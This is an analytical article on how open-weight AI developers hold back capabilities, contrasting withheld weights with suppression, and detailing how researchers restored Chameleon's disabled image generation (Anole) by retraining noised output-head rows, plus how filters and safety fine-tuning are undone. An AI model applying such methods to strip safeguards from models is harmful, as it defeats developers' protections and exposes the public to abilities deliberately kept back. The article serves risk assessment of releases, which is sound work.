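# Withholding Weights versus Suppressing Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Models

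## What an open-weight release contains and how a capability can be held back

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, Mistral and many other developers have released such models. A developer may still want to keep the public from using one of the model's abilities, such as copying a person's voice from a recording or helping someone make a pathogen. It can withhold the ability by leaving the parameters it needs out of the release, or suppress it by publishing those parameters but training the model not to use them. The two methods may look the same to someone who only types requests into the released model, since neither gives a useful response, but they may differ greatly for someone who can retrain it.

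### Weights and the files that hold them

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to compute an output from an input through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, a program sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), stresses how many resources training consumes. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained network without spending those resources.

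In a language model, text first passes through a tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words). The backbone, the large shared network that does most of the computation, turns the tokens read so far into a list of numbers, h. The output head then gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. It holds one row of weights wᵢ for each token i, and the score is the product wᵢ · h. The inference code, which is the program that runs the model, converts the scores into probabilities,

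pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

A model needs additional parts to handle images and sound. An encoder converts an image or recording into the internal form that the backbone works on, and a decoder converts that form back into an image or sound. In a modular design, the developer attaches these parts to the backbone as separate networks. In an early-fusion design, the developer trains one network from the start on text and other media, all converted into tokens in a single sequence.

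An open-weight release is a folder of files. For a copy of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files* lists four weight files totalling about 15 gigabytes, a 654-byte configuration file, tokenizer files of a few megabytes, a licence and a use policy. The folder does not include a program to run the model. Separate software does that, such as vLLM, a widely used inference program. Its documentation page *huggingface integration* explains that vLLM reads the configuration, tokenizer and weights from such a folder. The blog post *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) adds that the configuration file does not fully define the computation, and that the names of the weight arrays are only conventions until code interprets them. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a release is, likewise treats the architecture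 and the parameters as separate items and recommends separate files for them.

A developer can withhold a capability by leaving out a whole file, or a named block of arrays, if the capability is contained there. The developer cannot control the code that runs the model, because that code is on the user's machine.

A model's weights come in successive versions. Pretraining on trillions of tokens produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, and the result is called the post-trained model. This stage usually includes refusal training, which is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) that teaches the model to decline certain requests. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, distinguishes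 pretrained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights. Each is a complete set of numbers that a developer could publish or withhold.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but as NTIA points out, people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million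 downloads a month. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to hold back a capability before publication, using measures that can withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Three places to disable an ability

A developer's full system consists of b, the weights of the backbone, and c, the component that the capability needs. To withhold the capability, the developer publishes only b. To suppress it, the developer trains the full system further and publishes (b, c) + Δ, where Δ is the set of small changes this training made to the weights. The developer can also publish (b, c) unchanged and put the obstacle in the accompanying software, such as a filter that checks requests before the model receives them.

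Suppose that some tokens in a model's vocabulary stand for pieces of an image, so that the model can draw. The developer could delete the rows wᵢ of the output head that score those tokens, fine-tune the model until those scores are always very low, or leave the weights unchanged and ship inference code that excludes image tokens when choosing the next token. All three methods prevent the user from getting pictures, but they differ greatly in what someone would need from outside the release to restore image generation.

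Where the obstacle is in the software, an outsider needs no data and no training, only the skill to edit the program or use a different one. Casper and colleagues call this trivial for anyone with access to the model. Such filters are not worthless for that reason. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that they still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. (Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI is the Chinese developer of the GLM models.)

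An outsider needs some examples and a short training run to undo suppression. Any change to the weights that brings the behaviour back will do, so the outsider does not have to know Δ or reverse it exactly. If the developer has also published the unaltered weights, the outsider can use those without any training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the training that makes models resist misuse.

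Restoring a withheld capability takes more work, because the outsider must train a new component c′ that fits the backbone b. That means finding out what form of input or output b expects and collecting suitable data. Anyone who wants to clone voices with the speech models that Kyutai and Mistral published without the voice encoder would have to do this. But replacing missing parameters does not always take much effort. If the developer only deletes the image rows from the output head, b still computes an h that carries most of the information those rows would need, and the rows are a tiny share of the model. The effort needed to build c′ depends on how much of the capability's computation b already performs. In Chameleon, a Meta model that shares its weights across text and images and whose image generation Meta disabled, b performs a large part of that computation.

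The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same routes from the attacker's side: removing protective code, undoing earlier safety fine-tuning, and fine-tuning a model to perform better at something harmful. The last can add abilities that the full system never had, as well as restore those the developer disabled.

### Recovery cost

It would be convenient to sort releases into those whose missing ability can come back and those whose missing ability cannot. Casper and colleagues give the reason why this fails: with enough fine-tuning on enough data, people can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the work onerous. The yes-or-no question gets a yes every time. What does vary is the price, and a price means little until one knows what the ability cost in the first place. Recovery cost is therefore a ratio:

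R = (data, compute and skill needed to restore the ability) / (data, compute and skill needed to create it).

If R is close to 1, the release saves the outsider almost nothing, and the ability is absent for practical purposes. If R is close to 0, the published weights still contain almost all of the ability. It is then a latent capability, which the model does not show in normal use but regains with little further training.

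Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured such a ratio in training tokens. They trained some of their models to predict moves in chess games. The models read complete games, but when the king was in check, the researchers left the next move out of the training signal, so no model was directly trained to get out of check. They later restored that signal, counted the tokens the model needed to reach a fixed level of skill, and divided by the number a model of the same size needs from scratch. From the best-trained checkpoint of each run, the ratio was below 1%, or 3.1 to 7.5% including a short warm-up. As a control, they used a scrambled version of the rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. Learning it from the same checkpoints took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the true rule. The saving was therefore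 specific to the real skill, which the models had partly learned from the rest of the games.

The most relevant comparison for withholding and suppression is between models that were never trained in a skill and models that learned it and then lost it. Marosi and Antal made models lose the skill in several ways, including unlearning, which is training that reduces a particular ability. Starting from the same measured score, the never-trained chess models needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach the target than those that had lost the skill. When ordinary training resumed, still without any signal on positions in check, models that had undergone one form of unlearning recovered most of the skill within 12 training steps, while the never-trained models barely improved. Two models with equally poor test scores can therefore need very different amounts of training to reach the target. Among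 models that scored near the floor on a withheld skill, the score was a correct guide to which of two models would need more training 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a normally trained model performs the skill at the same stage of general progress was correct 85% of the time.

These are mostly small models and narrow skills, and the gap varies. In web-text models of 300 million parameters, the never-trained models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens on a grammar skill as the models that had undergone removal, but the removal methods had not reduced that skill to the never-trained level. The direction of the main result is still what one would expect if suppression leaves most of an ability in place.

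The ratio also depends on what one counts as recovered. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model with documents about the programming language Rust cut to 3% of their usual share, then restored the documents. The model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The ability to write Rust that compiles took longer to recover. The share of samples that compiled rose from 18% to 37% after additional training equal to 13% of the original run, compared with 41% for an unfiltered model that had continued training alongside it.

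The absolute cost matters as well as the ratio. Most individuals cannot afford one per cent of the cost of a frontier model, whereas the full cost of a minor skill may be very small. Casper and colleagues observe that even an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that researchers have not agreed whether to measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort. The cost also has to be paid only once because, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out, a capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

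### Interface abilities and knowledge

Whether a developer can withhold an ability depends on what kind it is. An interface ability, such as making images or copying a voice, gets a certain kind of signal into or out of a model. Knowledge, such as chemistry or how to write code, is what the model can state or work out once the signal is inside.

In a modular design, an interface ability such as audio input depends on an identifiable set of weights. The audio encoder is the only path from a sound wave to the backbone. The developer built it as a separate network, and the file stores its weights under their own names. Without those weights, the backbone cannot receive audio, and no prompt can replace them.

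Ordinary training does not sort a model's weights by subject, and questions about chemistry and cooking run through the same layers. Models also pick up skills from related material. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When these models faced their first check, their top-ranked legal reply still matched the human player's move in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models with full training. Removing an internal representation that links attacked squares to king moves made the skill only 2.9% harder to acquire. Casper and colleagues also report that large language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

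A developer can filter the training data to keep a model from learning the knowledge. Concordia AI and Z.AI rank this among the most durable defences, reasoning that nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. The chess results qualify that claim, since a model may learn part of a skill from data that the filter lets through. Unlike withholding an encoder, filtering can also leave a model able to use the missing knowledge when a user supplies it. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a language model whose developers had filtered out material on biological threats could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or paper along with them.

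The division has exceptions. In early-fusion models, even image generation is spread through shared weights. Conversely, some researchers have tried to steer selected knowledge into modules during pretraining so that a developer can leave those modules out. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that this has so far worked only at small scale.

Assessing a release's risk depends on knowing whether the files lack an ability or the model just doesn't display it. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and the definition of a dangerous dual-use model that NTIA uses applies even when the model has safeguards against the unsafe use. A list of the published parts helps considerably in determining whether an ability is missing when it depends on a separate component, such as a voice encoder or an image decoder,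 but for chemistry someone has to retrain the model and measure what it takes to bring the ability out.

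## Chameleon: image generation disabled in a model that shares weights across text and images

Chameleon is a family of models from FAIR, Meta's AI research division, that handle text and images as a single sequence of tokens. Meta described them in a paper in May 2024 and published the weights of two of them in June, after disabling their ability to produce images. In July, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reported in *ANOLE* that they had restored the ability in the smaller model with about half an hour of training. They called the restored model Anole. Chameleon is an early-fusion model, so it also uses most of its image-generation weights to read and write text.

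### From pixels to tokens and back

Chameleon converts pictures into tokens with a vector-quantization (VQ) model, which consists of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The dimensions appear in Hugging Face's *Chameleon*, a documentation page from the company that hosts many open-weight models and maintains Transformers, a widely used program for running them. The codebook has 8,192 entries, each a list of 256 numbers. The encoder reduces a picture of 512 × 512 pixels to 1,024 lists of the same length, which works out at one for every square of 16 × 16 pixels. The tokenizer then replaces each list z with the number of the closest codebook entry,

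k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖,

where eⱼ is the j-th entry. The picture is now a string of 1,024 whole numbers.

In vLLM's code for Chameleon, each codebook number corresponds to an ordinary token ID in the model's vocabulary, and the software puts one marker before the image and another after it. Image tokens make up an eighth of the vocabulary's 65,536 entries. Every entry, whether for text or images, has a row of 4,096 numbers in the same embedding table, which supplies the backbone's input. All tokens then pass through the same 32 layers.

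The model generates an image by predicting one token at a time, as it does with text. Chern and colleagues adapted an inference script that carries Meta's copyright notice. Once the opening marker appears, their version allows only image tokens, collects 1,024 of them and inserts the closing marker. It also runs the model on cut-down versions of the prompt and compares the scores, so that the image follows the prompt more closely. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024), a study of how fast such models run, also reports 1,024 tokens, which a "detokenizer" then turns into an image file.

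The detokenizer is the VQ decoder. It looks up the codebook entry for each number and computes pixels from the resulting grid, without receiving the prompt. What the picture shows, and where, depends on the tokens that the backbone and the output head have already chosen.

Chameleon needs four things to generate an image: the backbone, the 8,192 rows of the output head that score image tokens, the VQ decoder, and software that allows image tokens in the output. It does not need those output-head rows to read an image. In the default configuration that Hugging Face documents, the embedding table and the output head are separate sets of weights, so Meta could damage the image rows of the head without harming the model's ability to describe a photograph.

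### What Meta released

On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) announced that it was releasing "key components" of two safety-tuned Chameleon models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. The models accepted any mixture of text and images but produced only text. "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model," the company wrote. To explain this, it said only that risks remained despite its efforts. It hoped that researchers would use the released models to design new methods of detection and mitigation.

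Meta's code repository contained inference code, a browser tool for viewing the models' inputs and outputs, and a set of evaluation prompts, according to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon*. It did not include the weights. Users had to request access to them and then received a download link by email.

According to the paper's abstract, Chameleon understood and generated both text and images "all in a single model". Meta's announcement, however, reads as if the company withheld a separate image-generation model. If Meta did withhold a second set of weights, it was presumably another version of the same network.

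Meta's acceptable use policy for the release forbids users to circumvent safety measures "or to enable functionality disabled by Meta". The clause does not mention images, so it may be only legal caution. Still, "disabled" is an odd word for something absent from the files, and restoring image generation would fall under the clause as written. Meta's *Chameleon Research License* also limits use to noncommercial research.

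These terms don't change the weights. They may deter a company with lawyers, and they give Meta grounds for a complaint. But a user called eastwind uploaded an unofficial copy of the 7B release to Hugging Face as *meta-chameleon-7b*, where people could find the files without going through Meta's request form. Chern and colleagues published Anole for research use under the same licence as Chameleon.

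### What the published files contained

Sources disagree about the image decoder. Hugging Face's documentation describes the "image generation module" as not yet released, without specifying what it includes. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, kowaides asked how to test the quality of the VQ model's reconstructions. An unnamed respondent replied that Meta had not released the decoder, that the existing implementation supported only text generation, and that another lab had trained a decoder.

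If the respondent meant Anole, the reply does not match the paper. Chern and colleagues report training only the part of the output head that scores image tokens, yet Anole produces finished images, so they must have obtained a working decoder elsewhere. Their version of the inference script loads a single VQ checkpoint to both encode and decode images.

The size of that checkpoint also suggests that the decoder was probably included. In eastwind's copy, the tokenizer folder contains a 281-megabyte VQ file of 32-bit numbers, or about 70 million of them. Based on the layer sizes in Hugging Face's documentation, and assuming the standard layout for this type of network, the encoder and codebook should need roughly 29 million numbers, and a matching decoder roughly 39 million more. A file without the decoder should therefore be less than half as large. However, the listing does not show the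 names of the arrays, and an unofficial copy is weaker evidence than Meta's own download. Hugging Face may have left the decoder out when converting the release for its own software, which had no use for it. That would explain why kowaides could not find it.

The evidence about the output head is more direct. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a later post by Anole's developers on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, explains how they located the problem. The released model described pictures well, so they reasoned that the encoder and backbone must be working. When they plotted the head's weights, the rows for tokens 4 to 8197 looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added", while the text rows looked normal. That range contains 8,194 tokens, two more than the codebook, and the extra two may mark an image's start and end. After the developers retrained the image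 rows, the abnormal values disappeared and the model generated pictures.

The most likely explanation for the abnormal rows is that Meta changed them deliberately. They are exactly the rows someone would change to disable only image generation, and Meta's policy refers to disabled functionality. But a plot of weights cannot show intent, and Meta's announcement does not describe how the company disabled image output. A later stage of training might have damaged the rows by accident.

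Some software also blocked Chameleon from outputting image tokens. *llama : add support for Chameleon (#8543)*, a change to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, includes the step "suppress image token output". This mask is part of llama.cpp, so it isn't evidence of what Meta's own code did. The script that Chern and colleagues adapted contains a switch for allowing or forbidding images, but they may have added the switch themselves. Even if Meta's software had a mask, removing it would only have let through meaningless image tokens, because the head rows were damaged.

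If this reading is right, Meta published the backbone intact, and probably the decoder too, and suppressed image generation by changing about one weight in 200.

### Anole

Chern and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions in the city, froze almost all of Chameleon-7B and trained only the image part of the output head. They used 5,859 pictures from the art portion of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. *Anole*, the project's web page, gives the total as about 6 million image tokens, which agrees with 1,024 tokens per picture. They trained fewer than 40 million parameters, which took around 30 minutes on eight A100 data-centre processors.

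The resulting model could generate images from written descriptions and mix text with images, for instance in an illustrated recipe for cooking eggs. The paper shows examples, including a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant and dinosaurs walking through Times Square, and comments on how well they match their prompts. It reports neither scores nor the number of attempts behind each example. The examples are good evidence that the model could make recognisable pictures again, but poor evidence of how often it succeeded or how it compared with Meta's unreleased version.

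The later account on ICLR Blogposts describes the faults more openly. The developers repeated the training with the original method and 30,000 high-quality pictures, and saw no noticeable improvement. They then added 100,000 synthetic pictures, using the same method. Faces and waterfalls looked better, but the model still left out things the prompt asked for, such as pedestrians in a city street or a guitar in someone's hands.

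Training every parameter instead of only the image rows was difficult. With the same settings as the successful run, the model produced only striped images. In other attempts, the training error fell from 5 to 0.005 while the images became chaotic. After the developers changed the training objective, their 7B model scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangements named in the prompt. They describe this as comparable to Meta's unreleased 7B model. The original short method also worked on the larger Chameleon model, which scored about 10% higher than the 7B version on GenEval.

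Anole's image output had no safety training. Meta had tuned the released Chameleon models to refuse harmful requests, but those models answered only in text. Chern and colleagues state that they did not align Anole's image generation to ensure harmlessness, and they advise users to be careful. A developer who disables an ability may see little point in training it to behave safely. In that case, anyone who restores the ability gets it without the refusals that a normal release would have had.

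### What the restoration cost

The parameter count is easy to check. The image rows of the output head contain

8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432

weights, or about 33.6 million, which fits the "less than 40M" in the paper. They make up an eighth of the output head and about 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per weight they would fill 67 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the whole model.

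Eight processors running for half an hour come to 4 GPU-hours. To turn that into a recovery cost, one has to divide it by the compute that created the ability. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 7 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

An A100 can carry out at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second, so each trillion tokens would take at least 37,000 GPU-hours. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum. If Meta trained Chameleon-7B on a trillion tokens or more, as developers of models this size generally do, then for compute

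R ≤ 4 / 37,000 ≈ 0.0001.

The denominator in this estimate is debatable, because pretraining also taught the model to write and answer questions, so not all of the compute should be attributed to image generation. If only a tenth of it were, R would still be about 0.001. The amounts of data are similarly lopsided, at 6 million tokens (about 18 million counting the developers' three passes over them) compared with a trillion.

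The numerator is also incomplete. The 4 GPU-hours cover one successful run, but not the failed attempts or the work of noticing that the image rows were at fault, which took people who knew this kind of model well. For the first group to restore the ability, the skill required may have been a bigger obstacle than the computing time. Later groups could skip that work because Chern and colleagues published the weights, the training code and the data.

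R also depends on what counts as recovery, as it did when Marosi and Antal restored a model's knowledge of Rust. Recognisable pictures returned after half an hour. But to reach a score that its developers considered comparable with Meta's original, the 7B model needed full retraining of its weights and a new training objective. The developers don't report how many GPU-hours that work took.

### Where the ability lay

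The output head only multiplies h, the backbone's output, by fixed weights, so it cannot work out the layout of a scene or keep track of what the prompt mentioned. If retraining only the head's rows makes the model draw a croissant next to the coffee, then h must already contain the information about which patch comes next, in a form that a single multiplication can extract. That information comes from the backbone, which Chern and colleagues did not change. They similarly explain that Chameleon was pretrained on images as well as text, so it should in theory already be able to generate images.

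Anole's developers later tested this idea with far less data. They trained the output head of the original Chameleon on just four photographs of faces. The model then generated camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. None of these appeared in the photographs, so it had not learned what they look like from this training.

This result is stranger than the developers suggest, because four pictures contain only 4,096 image tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 codebook entries never occurred as a correct answer during training. The model may be able to draw passable pictures with only part of its codebook. Alternatively, the noise may not have completely erased the original values in the damaged rows, and a little training was enough to make them usable again. In that case, deleting the rows would have blocked image generation somewhat better than adding noise, though the run with 5,859 pictures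 suggests that the difference would have been small.

These experiments lack a control, because nobody retrained the head of a comparable model that had learned to read images but never to generate them. Learning to read images might by itself give h much of what image generation needs. In that case, half an hour of training would create more of the ability to generate images, and restore less of it, than it appears to. The difference matters mainly to developers choosing what to publish, because the obvious way to keep image generation out of an early-fusion model is to train it to read image tokens but never to predict them. It is unknown whether such a model would resist an attempt like Anole.

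Meta had few other options. It could not leave out the backbone, since the released model needs it for text. It could have deleted the image rows, which would have produced roughly the situation that Chern and colleagues dealt with. It could also have withheld the VQ decoder, and perhaps it did, if the respondent on Hugging Face was right. That would have added only a modest obstacle, because the release had to include the encoder for the model to accept pictures, and anyone with the encoder can turn ordinary photographs into codes and train a new decoder to reverse the process. Such a decoder has around 39 million parameters, far fewer than the backbone.

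### A harmless ability in a research release

One could reasonably reply that Chameleon was a research release and that image generation is mostly harmless. Other open-weight image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, were already available. Anole's images were small and often missed part of the prompt, so restoring the ability added little to what a malicious user could already do. Meta may have known how weak the obstacle was and decided that a damaged output head, a licence and a request form were enough. If so, the case is weak evidence of how carefully Meta would handle a dangerous ability.

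The reply is fair as a judgement of Meta's conduct, though Meta did consider image output risky enough to hold back. It does not affect the technical result, because the image rows were easy to retrain for a reason that would also apply to dangerous pictures: the backbone had already learned most of what image generation requires. A harmful ability would also attract people with more money and patience than a university group.

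A better reason for caution is that image generation is unusually easy to restore and to check. The missing weights formed one block with known positions, training data were plentiful, and anyone could see whether the model was drawing a dog. An attacker who wants to recover a disabled skill in chemistry may not know which weights to change, may lack training data, and may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible. Anole is therefore strong evidence about interface abilities in early-fusion models but weaker evidence about other suppressed capabilities.

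Others have since built on the restored model. In *Anole*, leloy published a version converted for Hugging Face's software and added support for structured sequences of text and images. Its page showed 2,026 downloads in one month. In *Thinking with Generated Images*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Anole to produce intermediate pictures for difficult prompts, either by drawing the requested objects separately before combining them or by criticising a first attempt and redrawing it. They report that performance on prompts with several objects rose from 38% to 57%. They chose Anole partly because its training had covered mixed sequences of text and images from the beginning, and Meta had paid for nearly all of that training.

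## Llama 3 and modular models: image and speech abilities held in separate parts

In July 2024, about five weeks after it released Chameleon, Meta published the language models of its Llama 3.1 series. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also describes versions that could interpret images, video and speech. These versions were modular, and Meta left the text model's weights unchanged while training the added parts. It could therefore publish the text model alone in July and add the image-reading parts in September. Neither the September release nor Llama 4, in April 2025, included the video or speech parts.

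### Attaching new inputs to a finished language model

Llama 3's image encoder has 850 million parameters. It divides a picture into patches and describes each patch with 7,680 numbers. The adapter that connects it to the backbone consists of cross-attention layers, in which each text token can draw on the patches relevant to it. Meta inserted one such layer after every fourth layer of the backbone. In outline, an inserted layer changes the backbone's internal vector h to

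h′ = h + A(h, v),

where v is the encoder's output and A is the computation that the new layer performs. If the user supplies no image, the software skips A, h stays as it was, and the model answers as the text model would.

Meta kept the language model frozen while it trained the encoder and adapter on about 6 billion image-text pairs, then on about 500 million more at higher resolution. Modular parts can be large. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the cross-attention layers alone add about 100 billion parameters. Modular parts can also work with a language model that has changed somewhat. Meta first trained the adapter with the base model, then replaced that model with the post-trained one and continued training only the encoder and adapter.

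The video parts build on the image parts. One network merges every 32 frames into one, and additional cross-attention layers pass the result to the backbone. Meta froze everything else while training the video parts.

Speech enters the language model differently, as vectors placed among the text tokens in its input. Meta first trained a speech encoder with a billion parameters on about 15 million hours of recordings. The encoder feeds an adapter of about 100 million parameters, which produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, in the same form as the vectors that represent words. Ten seconds of speech therefore takes up 125 positions in the sequence. Meta then trained the encoder and adapter together on transcribed speech, translations and spoken dialogue, again leaving the language model unchanged.

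For spoken replies, Meta used a proprietary text-to-speech system that reads out the model's text. The system also takes in internal vectors from Llama 3 8B, which help determine how to pronounce written forms such as "123" and how long, loud and high each sound should be. In comparisons with a similar system that lacked the vectors, listeners preferred Meta's version 60% of the time. The language model therefore improves the speech, but a text-to-speech system can work without it.

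### The staged release

On 23 July 2024, Meta released base and post-trained language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The paper says the multimodal versions were "still under active development and not yet ready for release" and gives no other reason for holding them back.

Two months later, Meta announced two models that accept images and text and answer in text (*Llama 3.2*, 2024). Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, lists their sizes as 10.6 and 88.8 billion parameters. Subtracting the text models' 8 and 70 billion leaves roughly 2.6 billion parameters for the image parts of the smaller model and 19 billion for the larger. Meta called the new models a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1 because it had not updated the language model while adding the image parts. They respond to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does, according to *Llama Herd Expands*, an article from the education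 company DeepLearning.AI.

This shows that a modular release leaves a developer free to add abilities later. The July files contained the language model on which Meta built its image-reading system, but that model could not read images by itself, and Meta could decide later whether to add the ability. The speech encoder and adapter likewise fit language models that are already public. If Meta released these two parts, or someone leaked them, they should work with copies of the models that people downloaded in 2024.

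Meta also used its licence to withhold the image models in the European Union. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the company would not offer its multimodal models there. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment." Axios traced the dispute to data protection law, specifically whether Meta could train on European users' posts. The Llama 3.2 terms grant no rights in the multimodal models to people and companies based in the EU, but they exempt end users of products that contain the models. Like Chameleon's licence, these terms do not change the model files.

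The policies for Llama 3.2 and Chameleon both forbid users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's announcement mentions no disabled function in Llama 3.2. The phrase is therefore probably standard wording, which makes it weaker evidence that Meta deliberately damaged Chameleon's output head.

### What happened to the speech parts

Axios described the planned multimodal models as able to reason across video, audio, images and text. The models Meta released in September handled only images and text, and Meta's announcement did not mention speech. The paper had led some users to expect more. In a Hugging Face thread about automatic speech recognition, *How to use the ASR on LLama3.1*, a user quoted the paper's description of the speech encoder.

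Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models for text and images, with training on video stills, but again included no speech component. Llama 4 had looked like the next opportunity to release one. The Decoder's *Meta plans multiple Llama 4 releases in 2025* reported that the new series would focus on reasoning and voice interaction, and Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling Llama 4 an "omni-model" in January 2025.

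That same month, Meta (2025) launched an assistant app with an experimental voice mode for users in four countries. This mode generates speech directly "instead of reading written responses". Llama 3's speech system did read written responses aloud, so the voice mode probably used a different system. Still, the launch shows that Meta was willing to offer some form of speech generation as a service while its downloadable Llama models had none.

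Meta did not explain the omission in its Llama announcements. In *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, a Reuters story, Jaiswal (2025) cited a report by The Information that the company worried Llama 4 was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation. Meta may have left out the speech parts because of poor quality, or because it wanted to keep a proprietary text-to-speech system private. Meta referred to remaining risks when it withheld Chameleon's image generation, but it made no such statement about Llama's speech parts, and their absence is not evidence of a safety decision.

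### Where the main architectures can be cut

A developer can leave out part of a model if none of the abilities it wants to keep depend on that part's output. Llama 3's speech encoder easily meets this condition because typed text never passes through it. For models that produce images or speech, whether a part can be left out depends on how much of the generation happens in the backbone.

Chameleon, which uses a shared vocabulary for text and images, does most of its image work in the shared transformer. Janus, a 2024 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is more modular, with one encoder for reading images, another for generating them, and separate output heads for text and image tokens. DeepSeek could have withheld the image head and still released a model that reads images and writes text. But both heads rely on the same transformer, which would still have learned to compute what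 the image head needs. Anole restored Chameleon's image generation by retraining only the image rows of its output head, and an outsider with an image decoder might be able to replace a missing image head in Janus about as easily.

Alibaba's Qwen team moved speech generation into a separate network. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model, the Thinker, that writes the answer and a second model, the Talker, that produces speech tokens from the Thinker's text and internal vectors. The team could train the two together, so the Thinker may retain traces of speech training. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the newer model's Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal vectors for text, because the words carry practically the same information. It still receives audio and image features, which it needs for tasks such as keeping a speaker's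 tone in a translation. The team stopped passing the text vectors for scale and control, including the option of giving the two models separate instructions. The change also made the Talker easier to remove or replace.

*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, describes running Qwen3-Omni's Thinker alone on one processor and giving it audio. The Thinker answered in text, and the developers needed a separate text-to-speech system to hear the reply. They also ran the Thinker and Talker together on their own hardware. Alibaba had therefore published the Talker too, though it could have withheld speech generation by leaving the Talker out.

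Newer models keep this division. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) still describes a Thinker and a Talker, with a new method of aligning text and speech. *XBot-Omni* (2026) describes a model for embodied interaction that copies this Talker design and adds an Actor, which reads the Talker's internal vectors while the Talker generates speech. A developer that removed the Talker from such a system would also remove one of the Actor's inputs.

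Another option is an external diffusion decoder, a separate network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, guided by text or vectors from the language model. The developer can leave the whole decoder out of the release. If the backbone was frozen while the decoder was trained, it retains nothing from that training. If the two were trained together, the backbone may have learned to plan pictures in the form that this decoder takes as input. If the decoder takes ordinary text, almost any image generator can replace it. *Llama Herd Expands* notes that Meta's assistant uses Llama 3.2 to help edit pictures. Llama 3.2 outputs only text, so some other model must draw the edited picture.

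Llama 4's image abilities are less separable than Llama 3's but more separable than Chameleon's. Meta trained Llama 4's image encoder separately, alongside a frozen Llama model, but pretrained the backbone on text, images and video together. Meta could have removed the encoder and still had a working text model, though its backbone would already have learned from images.

Some researchers are removing the encoder altogether. *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, by Fan, Wang and colleagues, describes Mel-LLM, a speech model that has no separate encoder. It passes patches of a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in a sound change over time, through one simple projection into the language model, which learns to interpret them with its own weights. Deleting the projection would leave nearly all the speech processing in the published backbone.

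| Design | What a developer could leave out | What still works | What the backbone keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on a frozen backbone (Llama 3) | Encoders, adapters, text-to-speech system | All text abilities, unchanged | Nothing from images or sound |
| Separate encoder, jointly trained backbone (Llama 4) | Image encoder | Text input and output | Visual knowledge and the ability to use the encoder's output |
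| Shared token vocabulary (Chameleon) | Image rows of the output head, image decoder | Text output and image reading | Most of the work of composing a picture |
| Separate image head, shared transformer (Janus) | Image head, generation encoder, image decoder | Text output and image reading | Probably about as much as in Chameleon |
| Speech generator fed by a language model (Qwen3-Omni) | Talker and the decoder that produces sound | Text answers to text, images and audio | Audio understanding, but little of the work of making sound |
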